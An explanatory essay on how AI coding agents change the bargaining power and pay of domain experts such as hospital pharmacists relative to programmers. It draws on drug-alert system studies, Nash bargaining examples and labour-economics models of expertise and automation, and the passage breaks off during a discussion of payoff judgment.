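# How AI shifts bargaining power between domain expertise and implementation skill

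## What are domain expertise and implementation skill, and why did each need the other?

Domain expertise is knowledge of a field's problems, rules and standards that lets a person decide what to do and judge whether it has been done well. Implementation skill is the ability to turn that decision into a finished product, such as code, a drawing, a typed document or a typeset page. For much of the twentieth century, different people usually had these two abilities. Engineers relied on draftsmen, lawyers relied on typists, and almost anyone who wanted software had to find a programmer. AI systems can now do a good part of the implementer's work and some of the expert's, which changes the terms on which experts and implementers deal with each other.

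A hospital pharmacist knows which drug combinations are dangerous, and a programmer can build a system that flags them. Hospitals have relied on such partnerships for half a century. *Computerized Medication Monitoring System* (Hulse, Clark and colleagues, 1976) describes an early system at LDS Hospital in Salt Lake City. Pharmacists, pharmacologists and physicians read the literature and set the criteria for each warning, and the software applied those criteria to every patient. One rule concerned digitalis, a heart drug that can become toxic when a patient's potassium runs low. If a patient on digitalis was not taking a potassium supplement and had a latest potassium reading below 3.4 milliequivalents per litre, the terminal displayed a message suggesting a supplement.

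The expertise in that rule is the choice of conditions and the number 3.4. The implementation is everything that let a machine find the latest laboratory result for any of thousands of patients and compare it with 3.4 in the roughly thirty seconds it took to enter an order.

In sixteen months the system checked 88,505 drug orders and issued 690 warnings, and physicians changed the treatment after 77% of them. Fewer than a third of the warnings were about interactions between two drugs. The largest group, 45%, came from checking a drug against a laboratory result, which required somebody to have connected the pharmacy's records to the laboratory's. Hulse and colleagues grant that a pharmacist with the patient's chart could have caught the two cases they recount in detail. But pharmacists did not have convenient access to the chart, let alone for every order.

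DaYi Hospital in Taiyuan, China, came to the same arrangement much later. Until 2013 its pharmacists checked every order by hand when they dispensed the drugs, nearly 5,000 orders a day. *A concise drug alerting rule set for Chinese hospitals and its application* (2016) describes how Zhang, Long and colleagues built a rule engine and a web tool, which the pharmacists used to write rules for 150 drugs. The engine could flag nothing until the pharmacists gave it rules based on what they already knew, and they needed the engine to apply that knowledge automatically. Over the next eighteen months the system raised 18,666 alerts, and doctors overrode only 15% of them.

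Doctors did override two thirds of one kind of alert, about the amount of fluid in which to dissolve a drug. The pharmacists could explain why: patients with kidney or heart failure may quite properly get less fluid than the drug's fact sheet requires. The software could not take account of this, because facts such as body weight and kidney function sat in other hospital databases in other formats, and extracting them was a programming problem that the team had not yet solved. *Overall performance* of such systems can be far worse for similar reasons. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* covers a large teaching hospital where prescribers overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts for very severe interactions, and it traces false alarms partly to missing patient details. (The two override rates are not really comparable, since only 63 of DaYi's alerts concerned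 interactions between drugs.)

Pharmacists' knowledge can also get lost when it is turned into code. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine failures in which software mishandled the way a patient takes a drug. Cyclosporine taken by mouth or into a vein suppresses the immune system, and drug levels need regular monitoring. Cyclosporine eye drops treat dry eyes and barely reach the bloodstream, but one alert called for monitoring patients on the drops too, until users complained. At several hospitals, an alert that should have suggested a beta-blocker for heart patients stayed off because they were already taking the beta-blocker timolol, but only as glaucoma drops. Another hospital had set its system to ignore duplicate drugs given by different routes, so it missed patients who were getting one blood thinner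 by mouth and another by injection.

Any pharmacist knows that eye drops differ from capsules with the same ingredient, but she may well not know that the software looks drugs up by ingredient and so groups the two together. A programmer would know this but see nothing wrong with it.

### What each side could do without the other

Economists call skills complementary when each is worth more if the other is present, as with the pharmacist's rules and the programmer's engine. A substitute can take the place of a skill and so lowers what people will pay for that skill. For example, a commercial drug-checking package is a substitute for the hospital's own programmer. The same thing can be a substitute for one person and a complement to another. A coding agent, an AI system that writes, runs and corrects software over many steps from instructions in ordinary language, may take the programmer's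 place and make the pharmacist's knowledge more valuable.

An outside option is what a party would get if it reached no agreement with the other. The DaYi team's outside option was to buy a commercial product. It chose not to, partly because the pharmacists would have had to tailor the rules to their hospital anyway. The programmer's outside option is another employer. Suppose the hospital pays him $60 an hour and the best alternative is a bank that would pay $50. The extra $10 is a rent, meaning pay above what a worker could earn in the next best job. If the hospital finds someone equally good who will work for $52, the programmer could lose most of that rent even though his skill hasn't changed.

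Bargaining power is a party's ability to get a larger share of the value that the two produce together. It depends mainly on the party's outside option, which is what it could get elsewhere, and on how easily the other side can find a replacement. Two parties can therefore need each other and still have unequal bargaining power. The pharmacist can keep checking orders by hand without a programmer, though slowly. The programmer's engine has nothing to check without a pharmacist, but he can sell his skill to banks and airlines.

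### Jobs as collections of tasks

A job is a collection of tasks, or units of work, and technology may take over some of them while leaving the rest. Asking whether AI can replace "the programmer" is therefore too coarse. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) gives the example of making a shirt, which involves designing it, spinning the yarn, weaving, dyeing, keeping the accounts and selling the result. A firm can use either people or machines for each task.

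Much of this way of thinking goes back to Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, who asked which tasks a computer could perform. Their answer was those that follow explicit rules, which they called routine. Other tasks resisted because nobody could write the rules down. "We can know more than we can tell", as the philosopher Michael Polanyi put it, and their examples were driving through city traffic and deciphering the handwriting on a cheque. That boundary has not held. Systems that learn from examples now do both, and write programs as well, without anyone spelling out the rules. The economics built on the boundary is still useful, though, and it fits in one line:

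Q = (R + C)^(1−β) × N^β

Q is output, R is routine labour, C is computing, N is nonroutine labour, and β is a number between 0 and 1. The plus sign means that computing substitutes for routine labour, one unit for one unit. The multiplication means that both complement nonroutine labour, so more of either makes each unit of N more productive. One of the paper's examples is a lawyer who does better legal research with better search tools.

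If β is one half and we start with one unit of each kind of labour and no computers, output is 1, and more of either kind of labour would add output at a rate of 0.5 per unit. Adding three units of computing doubles output to 2. It also doubles the rate for nonroutine labour, to 1, but halves the rate for routine labour, to 0.25. In a competitive market pay follows these rates, so a worker who stays in routine work earns half as much for the same work. The American data fit the general pattern. Autor and colleagues found that routine work declined from the 1970s onwards and nonroutine analytic and interactive work rose, mostly in the industries that were computerizing fastest.

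Acemoglu and Restrepo distinguish two effects of automation on workers. Machines take over some of their tasks (displacement), but they also lower costs, which raises output and with it the demand for labour in the remaining tasks (productivity). Other technologies create new tasks in which people have the advantage (reinstatement). At DaYi, someone must now read the alert logs and revise the rules that fire too often, a task that did not exist when pharmacists checked everything by hand. Such new tasks matter across the economy. Acemoglu and Restrepo cite an estimate that about half of American employment growth from 1980 to 2015 came in occupations whose job titles or tasks had changed.

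The total paid to labour equals value added, which productivity gains raise, times labour's share of it, which displacement lowers. In the simplest version of the model, labour's share equals its share of the tasks. If people perform 60% of the tasks and machines take over a sixth of those, labour's share falls to 50%, and value added has to grow by a fifth to keep total pay the same. A technology that is only slightly better or cheaper than the workers it replaces will not raise value added that much. AI exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could perform or speed up, does not by itself predict job losses because it leaves out the size of the savings and the new tasks.

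The basic model in Restrepo's *Automation* (2023) assumes that every firm pays the going wage and that nobody earns a rent. Those assumptions are reasonable for studying what a type of labour is worth across an economy, but they leave out how one pharmacist and one programmer, each costly to replace, bargain over how to split what they make together.

### Producing more and earning less

A tool that makes a worker more productive may also raise her pay, but that depends on how many others can do the same work and how much of it buyers want. Suppose a coding agent lets a pharmacist build an alert system by herself in a week. If she is the only pharmacist in the city who can do this, hospitals will pay her well. If every pharmacist in the city can do it, she can't ask for much more than the next one would accept, even though her output is the same. Her pay could still hold up if cheaper systems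 led hospitals to order many more of them, but she doesn't control that demand.

Autor and Thompson (2025) argue in *Expertise* that expertise earns a premium because it is scarce and people who lack it cannot take the job. When a machine takes over the part of a job that required training, more people can enter. Something like this happened to inventory clerks. Computers took over many of the tasks that had required training, leaving largely counting, stocking and weighing. Between 1980 and 2018, the number of stock and inventory clerks in the United States nearly tripled and their real hourly pay fell by about an eighth. One occupation is weak evidence because much else changed in the American economy over those years, but Autor and Thompson find the same tendency across 303 occupations.

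### Programming is a domain too

Domain expertise and implementation skill are harder to separate in practice than the division between pharmacist and programmer suggests. Software has its own problems, rules and standards, and knowledge of one particular program can be as specialised as knowledge of drugs.

*Programming as Theory Building* (Naur, 1985) describes two groups of programmers who worked on the same compiler, a program that translates a programming language into machine instructions. Group A wrote the compiler, and group B set out to extend it with the full program text, extensive documentation and advice from group A. In several major cases, group B proposed changes that did not use facilities already built into the compiler and would have wrecked its design. Members of group A saw this at once and offered simple solutions within the existing structure. Other programmers later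 worked on group B's version without group A's guidance. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible, but the additions had made it useless.

Both groups could program, but group A also had domain expertise in the compiler. Similarly, a senior engineer who has maintained a hospital's alert system for years is an implementer compared with the pharmacist, but a domain expert compared with the programmer who joined last month.

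Programmers also pick up domain expertise. A good programmer of pharmacy systems, for example, usually knows some pharmacy. *A field study of the software design process for large systems* drew on interviews with staff from 17 large projects and named the thin spread of knowledge about the application's field as one of three problems that affected productivity and quality. *The Relevance of Application Domain Knowledge* argues that programmers read code differently when they know the field it serves, working down from its purpose instead of piecing together what it does from the details.

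Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of how people use the company's coding agent, offers a workable test that applies to tasks rather than job titles. It separates planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as done) from execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write, which commands to run), and attributes about 70% of planning decisions and 20% of execution decisions to people. By this test, people use domain expertise to decide what to do and what counts as done, and implementation skill to carry it out. A senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust is a beginner at that task. An accountant who has never programmed in Python is still an expert at her task if she can state exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce and spot the case it gets wrong.

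The test is hard to apply to "which approach to take". Whether an alert looks drugs up by ingredient or by individual product determines whether patients on eye drops get the wrong warning, yet it sounds like a technical choice, and a programmer would normally make it. People also often find out what they want only once something is running. *On the inevitable intertwining of specification and implementation* disputes the idea that one can finish specifying a program before starting to build it. DaYi's rule about skin tests is a small example. The designers meant the flag as a general reminder to nurses that a drug carries a risk of allergy. Many doctors took it as a statement about the individual patient, left it unset when they knew that the patient was not allergic, and overrode 41.5% of the resulting alerts. The ambiguity was in the specification from the start, but finding it took a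 working system and a year and a half of logs. Whoever builds the system ends up making some of these decisions, so a pharmacist who takes over the building with a coding agent also takes over those decisions, perhaps without noticing.

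## How do two people who need each other divide what they earn, and what does AI change?

A pharmacist who can build an alert system with a coding agent may still prefer to build it with a programmer, but no longer needing the programmer can by itself change how they split the fee.

Suppose a hospital pays two people a fee that leaves them $100,000 after other costs, and neither can earn anything from the job without the other. Each could claim to have produced the whole $100,000, so we can't decide who should get what just by looking at the work each did.

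In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for such cases. Each party gets what he or she could have earned without the other, and they share whatever is left. For the expert:

expert's income = d_E + b × (V − d_E − d_I)

V is the value the two produce together, and d_E and d_I are the outside options of the expert and the implementer. The part in brackets is the surplus, their gain from working together, and b is the expert's share of it. With V = 100, both outside options at zero and b = 1/2, each gets 50.

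Now suppose a coding agent can do the implementation. The result is a little worse and the agent costs money, so the pharmacist would net 75 on her own. The surplus from working with the programmer is now only 25, and she gets 75 plus half of that, or 87.5. He gets 12.5, which means he has lost three quarters of his income. They may well keep working together, and she may never use the agent.

Nash argued that the parties should choose the division that maximizes the product of their gains over working alone. If she takes 87.5, each gains 12.5, and the product is about 156. If she took only 80, she would gain 5 and he would gain 20, for a product of 100.

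Setting b at one half is a convention. Mengano (2025), in *Trends in Worker Bargaining Power*, estimated that workers bargaining with employers get 17% of the surplus in the United States and 25% in France. (Economists often call b itself "bargaining power", but here the term also covers outside options.) If the programmer works for the pharmacist's firm and gets 17% of the surplus, he starts with 17 and ends with 4.25, the same three-quarters loss from a much lower start. Mengano also found that the American figure had halved since the 1980s, though technology seemed to have contributed little to the decline.

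### Would she really walk out?

Suppose instead that the agent does poor work, so the pharmacist would net only 40 alone. Nash's rule still gives her a raise, to 40 plus half of 60, or 70. But she already gets 50 by working with the programmer, so leaving would cost her 10. He has no reason to believe she would leave, and might reasonably object to giving up any of his share.

Under the outside-option principle, an alternative matters only if it beats the share a party would get anyway, and then the party gets just enough to stay. If the pharmacist's alternative is worth 40, the split remains 50 to 50. If it is worth 75, she gets 75 and the programmer gets 25. She can't push him down to 12.5, because she gains nothing by leaving once he has offered her 75.

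*Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) derives the principle from a simple game. Two people take turns making offers, every refusal delays the deal, and anyone who has just refused an offer may leave for good. If each round of delay reduces the value of a deal by 5%, the person who makes the first offer proposes to keep about 51.3 out of 100, and the other accepts 48.7. The option to leave for 40 doesn't change the split, because staying is worth more. If the two are equally patient, the split gets closer to even as the time between offers shrinks. If the programmer is twice as impatient as the pharmacist, perhaps because he has rent to pay, she gets two thirds.

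*The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) showed that alternating offers lead to Nash's rule if the disagreement payoffs are chosen correctly. The division depends on what happens to the two parties while they have not agreed.

A contract to maintain the alert system brings in money every month. If the pharmacist and the programmer fall out, the pharmacist can keep the system running with the agent and collect her 75 while they argue. She is in no hurry to settle and he is earning nothing, so Nash's rule fits. It also fits a strike, where the relevant payoffs are what each side receives while the strike lasts. And it fits if something outside the pair's control could end the talks, such as a hospital administrator losing patience and giving her the job alone.

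A single project is different because once the pharmacist builds the system with the agent, there is nothing left to negotiate. She can use her alternative only by giving up on the programmer, so the outside-option principle fits. Many real cases will fall in between. If delay and the risk that talks collapse matter equally, the formula in Binmore and colleagues' survey counts only half of what she would have after a collapse. An alternative of 40 then counts as 20 in Nash's rule, and she gets 60.

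The two rules predict different effects as AI improves. Suppose that what the pharmacist can net alone rises from 20 to 40, then 60, then 80. Under Nash's rule, her income rises from 60 to 70, 80 and 90, so the programmer's income falls from the start. Under the outside-option principle, her income goes from 50 to 50, 60 and 80. It doesn't change until her alternative passes 50, and after that each further improvement in her alternative reduces the programmer's income by the same amount. Stable pay is therefore poor evidence that AI hasn't weakened the implementer's bargaining position, since the agents may just not have reached the threshold yet.

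### What people do when they bargain

Laboratory experiments give some support to the outside-option principle, which predicts that unattractive outside options make no difference to the split. *An Outside Option Experiment* (1989) tested this prediction against the usual practice of putting outside options into Nash's rule, and the prediction did well.

People also seem to keep to equal splits for longer than either theory predicts. Anbarci and Feltovich (2013), in *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?*, found that subjects responded only about half as much as theory predicts when their own or their opponent's alternative changed. At that rate, a pharmacist with an alternative of 40 would get 60 instead of 70. With an alternative of 75 she would get 68.75, which is less than she could get by leaving, so a programmer who offered only that would lose her.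 In a later experiment by Anbarci and Feltovich (2017), one side's alternative was worth more than half the total about a quarter of the time, and subjects still took too little advantage of a strong position.

Wages outside the laboratory are harder to interpret. *Wages and the Value of Nonemployment*, by Jäger, Schoefer and colleagues, examines four large reforms of unemployment benefits in Austria. More generous benefits improve a worker's outside option, so Nash's rule predicts that wages will rise by 24 to 48 cents for each extra dollar of benefits. They rose by less than one cent, even for low-paid workers and people who had recently been unemployed. That is about what one would expect if nobody takes seriously a worker's threat to quit and live on benefits.

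Employers' alternatives may matter more. Arnoud (2019), in *Automation Threat and Wage Bargaining*, combined a large American household survey with an index of how easily machines could do each job. The threat of automation lowered wages even where firms had not adopted the technology, and it reduced the reward for experience in an occupation. *Automation, Bargaining Power, and Labor Market Fluctuations* builds a similar threat into a model of the business cycle. In the model, firms are more willing to automate during booms, which holds wages down when workers would otherwise gain.

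I see no real conflict between the Austrian and American findings, because few workers would prefer unemployment to their jobs, whereas an employer might actually prefer the machine. The role of unions is less clear. Arnoud found a larger effect where unions were stronger, perhaps because their members had more to lose. But Byambasuren (2025), in *Automation Threat and Labor Market Power*, found that robots increased employers' power over routine workers in the parts of East Germany where unions were weaker. Both studies concern older kinds of automation, and neither covers two specialists who share a fee.

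### When AI supplies the expertise

The same arithmetic applies in reverse if the programmer can ask an AI system which drug combinations are dangerous and which laboratory results to check. Suppose he makes some mistakes that a pharmacist would have caught, but still nets 60 alone. If the pharmacist has no alternative of her own, Nash's rule gives him 60 plus half of the remaining 40, or 80, and leaves her with 20. The outside-option principle gives him 60 and her 40.

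AI may well do both things at once. If she can net 75 alone and he can net 60, they could earn 135 on separate projects, against 100 together. Nash's formula would then give her 57.5 and him 42.5, less than each could earn alone, so both would refuse to work together. This assumes that two projects are available. If only one hospital in the region wants an alert system, they become competitors for the same sale.

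It also assumes that the two gain nothing from AI when they work together, which seems unlikely. In Gans and Goldfarb's *O-Ring Automation*, the qualities of the different tasks multiply, and a worker who hands one task to a machine has more time for the others. A pharmacist who no longer spends her afternoons explaining eye drops to a programmer might write much better rules. If AI raised the pair's joint value to 140, they would earn 5 more together than separately, and Nash's rule would give them 77.5 and 62.5. Both would be far better off than before, but with so small a surplus they would have very little reason to stay together.

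### Everybody else has the same tool

So far there has been one pharmacist, one programmer and a hospital that pays whatever the system is worth. All three assumptions matter.

If ten other programmers could do the job equally well and would otherwise earn 10, the pharmacist never had to give the programmer 50. She could hire any of them for a little over 10 and keep almost 90. She would therefore have no use for a coding agent that lets her net 75 alone, and the agent would not threaten the programmers. AI can take away an implementer's rent, meaning pay above what they could earn elsewhere, only if they were earning one. The implementers with the most to lose in this way are therefore those who used to be hard to replace, though a much better agent would threaten the others too.

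The pharmacist can't count on her 75 either once other pharmacists subscribe to the same agent. In Binmore and colleagues' survey, a seller who faces two equally keen buyers gets the full value of the good. The hospital is in the seller's position, with one job to give and two pharmacists who want it.

A weaker rival reduces the better pharmacist's share by less. If the rival could produce a system worth only 60, the hospital can hold out for 60 and the better pharmacist keeps 15. A rival whose system would be worth only 30 makes no difference, because the hospital would get half of the 75, or 37.5, anyway. These results depend on both pharmacists hearing the hospital's offers and being able to bid against each other. If the hospital has to telephone them one at a time, the better pharmacist gets half of the 75 in the model, even when her rival is nearly as good.

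The hospital can also buy an AI agent. Suppose its staff can use it to make a system worth 70 to the hospital without outside help. A pharmacist working alone with AI offers a system worth 75, so she adds 5, which is the most she can expect to get. Under Nash's rule she would get 2.5.

The programmer becomes useful again at this point. Together, the pharmacist and he still produce something worth 100, which is 30 more than the hospital can manage. If the hospital keeps 70 and the two split the rest evenly, they get 15 each. Her threat to build the system without him no longer helps her, since 5 is less than 15. Her income has gone from 50 to 75 to 15 as AI spread from her to her client, and his has gone from 50 to 25 to 15. (This treats the pair as one party when they deal with the hospital. Bargaining among three is much less settled, and Binmore and colleagues describe a three-person version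 in which any division at all can be an equilibrium.)

There is some reason to think that whoever does the part AI can't do will collect the gains. In the model of *Digital Abundance Meets Scarce Architects* (2025), an input that complements capital and labour and is in short supply becomes a bottleneck that limits the output of the whole process, and it takes a growing share of national income. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) gives the example of corn. Combine harvesters have brought the farm price down to about 10 cents a pound, while a pound of corn chips costs around $4. Most of the difference pays for steps such as trucking, processing and stocking shelves that still need a lot of human work.

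But people who stock shelves are not well paid. The chips can't reach the customer without them, yet many people can do the job, so no individual can hold out for more. Everyone who works at a bottleneck shares the payment that goes to it. When AI takes over one of two complementary skills, the person with the other skill gains only if clients still need it, few people have it and newcomers can't easily acquire it. Autor and Thompson's inventory clerks were still needed but no longer scarce. Even an expert who meets all these conditions may have to share her gain with the company that sells the agent, since her 75 is what remains after she pays for the agent.

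### Pay inside a team

Many experts and implementers are employees whose manager decides what each of them is paid, so they don't negotiate over a fee. *Artificial Intelligence in Team Dynamics* (Cheng, Dogan and Yildirim, 2025) models a project that passes through several workers in turn, usually three. Their tasks are complementary, and each worker can see whether the one before him did his part. The manager sees only whether the project succeeded, and pays only if it did.

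If the first worker slacks off, the second notices and does the same, and then so does the third. Because of that prospect, a fairly small reward is enough to keep the first worker working. Nobody comes after the last worker, so he needs the largest reward.

The manager can now give some of the work to an AI agent that always does its task and costs as much as a worker's effort. Cheng and colleagues find that the cheapest policy is to replace the first worker on some projects and the last on others, without telling the rest of the team. The middle worker always stays, because he connects the other two. The pay of the first and middle workers goes up, though their work is no more valuable. They know that an agent further down the line may do its part whatever they do, so slacking is less likely to ruin the project. The manager therefore has to pay them more to keep them from slacking.

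The following figures apply their formulas to a project that succeeds only if all three of its tasks succeed. Each task is certain to succeed if the worker makes an effort, which costs him $100, and has a 50% chance if he doesn't.

| Worker | Pay on success without AI | Pay on success with AI | Projects on which AI replaces him | Average gain per project without AI | Average gain per project with AI |
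|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $114 | $133 | 45% | $14 | $18 |
| Middle | $133 | $163 | none | $33 | $63 |
| Last | $200 | $200 | 55% | $100 | $45 |

A worker's gain is his pay minus the cost of his effort, averaged over all projects, including those that go to the AI. With AI, the last worker loses more than half of his gain, and the three workers' combined gain falls from about $148 to $127. Someone who looked only at the pay columns would conclude instead that AI had been good for everybody and had narrowed the gap between the best and worst paid by about a fifth.

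In Cheng and colleagues' model, workers all earn less when their tasks depend on each other more strongly, since a worker who knows that his slacking would sink the project needs little extra reason to work. Bargaining theory would lead us to expect indispensable workers to earn more, but the workers in this model cannot hold out for a share of the proceeds. AI also does less to narrow the gap when tasks are more interdependent. If the chance of success without effort is one in ten instead of one in two, AI shrinks the gap by only about 8%. The workers are identical except for their place in the line, so we can't use the model to predict whether a pharmacist does better than a programmer.

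*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) models people who differ in how much they know. The less knowledgeable become "workers", who do routine jobs and ask for help when they get stuck, and the more knowledgeable become "solvers", who help them. Competition sets everyone's pay. This split only roughly matches the one between implementers and domain experts, because a programmer and a pharmacist differ more in what they know than in how much.

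An AI that can work independently and knows about as much as a worker benefits the most knowledgeable people, who can now apply their expertise to cheap AI labour. The least knowledgeable lose because they have to compete with the AI for routine work. They also get worse help with hard problems, because the best solvers, who used to provide that help, leave to supervise AI instead. If the AI knows as much as a solver, people at both ends gain. The least knowledgeable get cheap help with hard problems, the most knowledgeable get capable assistants, and some former solvers return to routine work.

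The results change again if the AI can only give advice. It then competes with the solvers rather than the workers, and the least knowledgeable people gain most. A rule that confined AI to giving advice would therefore protect the implementer, but total output would be lower than with an AI that works independently. Coding agents already work independently for many steps at a time, so they are closer to the kind of AI that favours the expert.

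None of these models implies that teams must shrink as soon as AI arrives. In *AI and the Research Team*, Fourie considers laboratories where AI takes over some of the members' tasks but also makes each piece of work cheaper, so the laboratory takes on more of it. These teams grow at first and shrink later. Where AI could eventually do all of the members' tasks, team size typically peaks when AI already does nearly all of them, a point Fourie forecasts will come between 2026 and 2030. An implementer on such a team could therefore see it keep growing until there is little work left for its members.

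## When AI takes over part of the work, does the remaining skill gain or lose value?

Even if an implementer's team keeps growing, his pay may rise or fall as AI takes over more tasks, depending on which tasks it takes. Computers took over much of the routine work of both American accounting clerks and the inventory clerks described earlier, but pay in the two occupations moved in opposite directions.

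| | Workers in 1980 | Workers in 2018 | Real hourly pay in 1980 | Real hourly pay in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Inventory clerks | 0.538 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Autor and Thompson estimated these figures from census data, and they attribute the difference to the tasks computers left for people. Accounting clerks no longer had to do basic bookkeeping, so they could spend their time on problems and decisions that require training. Inventory clerks lost the tasks that had required training, such as computing prices, and kept the simpler ones.

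Real hourly pay across the American economy rose by about a quarter over the same period, so part of the accounting clerks' raise only kept pace with the average worker's. They gained about 10% on the average worker, while inventory clerks fell about 30% behind.

Employers spent about the same on accounting clerks in 2018 as in 1980, even though each clerk earned more. An hour's work by all accounting clerks together cost about $21 million in 1980 and $20 million in 2018. For inventory clerks, whose job had lost its expertise, the cost rose from under $8 million to over $18 million, but that money was divided among many more people.

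### The hardest task left in the job

In a lecture, Autor and Thompson illustrate the value of scarcity with two jobs that both prevent collisions. Far more people could work as crossing guards than as air traffic controllers. The median crossing guard in the United States earns $36,370 a year, while the median air traffic controller earns $137,380.

In their model of automation, they assume that expertise has a single ranking, so a worker can do every task at or below her own level and none above it. They also assume that each worker must do all the tasks in her job that machines don't do. For example, professionals who travel for work file their own expense claims because only they know why they spent the money.

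Suppose a pharmacist's job consists of counting tablets, which takes expertise of level 2, and checking for dangerous combinations, which takes level 8. Only people at level 8 or above can hold the job. If a machine counts the tablets, the job still requires level 8, and the pharmacist can spend the time she saves on checking. She gets more done and her pay rises. If AI does the checking instead, anyone at level 2 or above can hold the job. More people enter and pay falls, even though each of them serves more patients than the pharmacist did. Satellite navigation had a similar effect in London, where it let drivers who had never memorised the streets compete with the city's taxi drivers.

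In the model, automation starts with the easier tasks and moves on to harder ones. Pay in a skilled job rises with each step until automation reaches the job's hardest task, then drops at once to what an untrained worker earns. A pharmacist could therefore get raises for years as AI took over the easier parts of her work, and reasonably conclude that AI was good for pharmacists, only for her pay to fall when AI could also do the hardest part, the checking. Automation always raises total output in this model, but it always leaves someone worse off.

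The model fits inventory clerks better than it fits accounting clerks. It predicts that when automation removes only the easier tasks, the number of workers stays the same, because everyone who could do the job before can still do it. The occupation would shrink only relative to others that have become easier to enter. However, the number of accounting clerks fell by almost a third.

Autor and Thompson acknowledge another plausible explanation for falling employment. If software lets one clerk do the work of two, and firms need only so many accounts reconciled, they will employ fewer clerks. The model excludes this by assuming that when something becomes cheaper to produce, its price falls and buyers spend more on it in total.

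### Counting rare words

To test the model on more than two occupations, Autor and Thompson used the words in official task descriptions to measure how much expertise each task takes. Experts invent words for things they often discuss and other people rarely do. Two economists who meet as strangers, for example, will use ordinary language until they discover that they share a profession, and only then talk about "elasticity".

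A word therefore counts as expert if it is rare and most of its uses come from one field. "Pernicious" is also rare, but it is used in law, medicine and literature, so it is weaker evidence of a person's occupation. Autor and Thompson took word frequencies from a guide for educators that covers 140,000 words, averaged the scores of the words in each task, and then averaged the task scores in each occupation.

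The method misjudges some words and occupations. It rated "mop" as an expert word because the word is rare in the texts behind the guide, and Autor and Thompson corrected such cases with a list of words that American fourth graders know. Executives still score as less expert than their pay suggests, because their job descriptions contain vague phrases such as "improve efficiency". Even so, the scores account for 32% of the differences in pay between occupations in 1980 and 49% in 2018, and they predict pay even among occupations whose workers have similar education.

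Autor and Thompson then compared the government's lists of job tasks from 1977 and 2018. Because the lists describe the same task in different words, they used a language model to turn each description into numbers that represent its meaning, and matched descriptions whose numbers were close. They checked 600 proposed matches by hand to set the threshold for a match. File clerks, for example, still put papers into cabinets, but they no longer punch data onto cards. Dispatchers no longer reroute messages through submarine telegraph cables, which lowered the expertise of their job. The expertise of proofreaders' work rose because they no longer have to lay the proof and the original side by side on a reading board.

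Across 303 occupations, pay and employment moved as the model predicts. A higher level of expertise limits who can do the work. If an occupation's expertise rose over a decade by a tenth of the standard deviation across occupations, its pay rose by about 1.8% and its employment fell by about 5%, relative to other occupations. More tasks increase demand for the people who do them. An occupation with 10% more tasks had about 3.3% higher pay and 14% higher employment.

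These effects explain only a small part of the changes in pay and employment. Changes in expertise alone explain about 3.5% of the variation between occupations in pay growth and 2% in employment growth. Changes in the number of tasks explain 8% and 13%, respectively. Even someone who knew exactly how AI would change the expertise each job requires would still predict pay and employment rather poorly.

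The comparison also doesn't show that automation caused the changes. To test this, Autor and Thompson calculated how each occupation's expertise would have changed if it had lost all its routine tasks from 1977, the tasks computers were best at. Compared with similar occupations, 127 should have lost expertise and 173 should have gained it. Pay fell behind in the occupations that should have lost expertise and pulled ahead by a similar amount in those that should have gained it.

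The evidence on employment is weaker. The same test finds no clear effect across all the occupations. A strong effect appears only when Autor and Thompson leave out four occupations whose employment collapsed, including telephone operators and textile machine operators. They exclude these because their model assumes that every job contains some tasks no machine can do. But these cases are the most informative for an implementer who wonders whether a coding agent will take over his whole job. The test omits typists altogether because all their tasks counted as routine, which left no remaining skill to measure.

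Autor and Thompson also can't separate changes in pay for people who stayed in an occupation from changes in who works in it. They treat the set of tasks in each job as given, although an employer may respond to AI by dividing the work differently. They call their evidence illustrative rather than definitive.

### Noticing what to improve

People with a lot of expertise may still not think of a good use for it. In *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) ask which abilities become more valuable with tools like the computer, which Steve Jobs called a bicycle for the mind. They separate implementation skill from two kinds of judgment. Opportunity judgment is the ability to notice that something is worth starting or improving, and payoff judgment is the ability to choose the right action once the situation is known.

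Suppose a pharmacist is improving her hospital's alert system. She has a chance g of noticing something worth changing. If she notices something, she makes the change, gains a net benefit of M after the cost of her effort, and looks for another improvement. If she doesn't, she stops. The expected value of the whole process, V, is then

V = g × (M + V)

because with probability g she gains M and is back where she started. Subtracting gV from both sides gives V × (1 − g) = gM, and therefore

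V = gM / (1 − g)

Suppose a coding agent makes each improvement cheaper and better, so that M doubles from 1 to 2. A pharmacist with a g of 0.5 makes one improvement on average, so her V rises from 1 to 2. A pharmacist with a g of 0.9 makes nine on average, so her V rises from 9 to 18. The second pharmacist gains nine times as much, even though both use the same agent and get the same benefit from each improvement.

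The better pharmacist is still worth nine times as much as the other after the agent arrives, but the difference between them has grown from 8 to 16. This difference would shrink if the agent could also suggest what to improve, because g would then no longer depend only on the pharmacist. The basic model assumes that tools leave g unchanged. Whether AI will acquire this kind of judgment is a separate question.

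By the same formula, an automated system with nearly human judgment may still not be good enough to replace the human. If the system noticed opportunities only 90% as often as the better pharmacist, its g would be 0.81 and V would fall from 9M to about 4.3M. The system would have to get more than twice as much out of each improvement to make up for this. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that better tools can make full automation less attractive, because they also raise the value of the person using them. Their argument depends on the automated system's judgment being fixed and unable to adapt to each case.

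### Why knowing the right answer may be worth less

Payoff judgment can benefit from AI in the same way, because an AI system that diagnoses a disease helps a doctor much more if the doctor knows the right treatment. But people with a good tool also tend to put in less effort themselves, which can reverse this effect.

Suppose a hospital gains $1,000 each time a pharmacist correctly understands a patient's situation and then does the right thing about it. Without AI, she spends $150 worth of effort on each case and understands 80% of them. With AI, she spends $50 worth and understands 70%. If she knows what to do in half of the cases she understands, the average net value of her work per case rises from $250 to $300, so she is right to use the tool.

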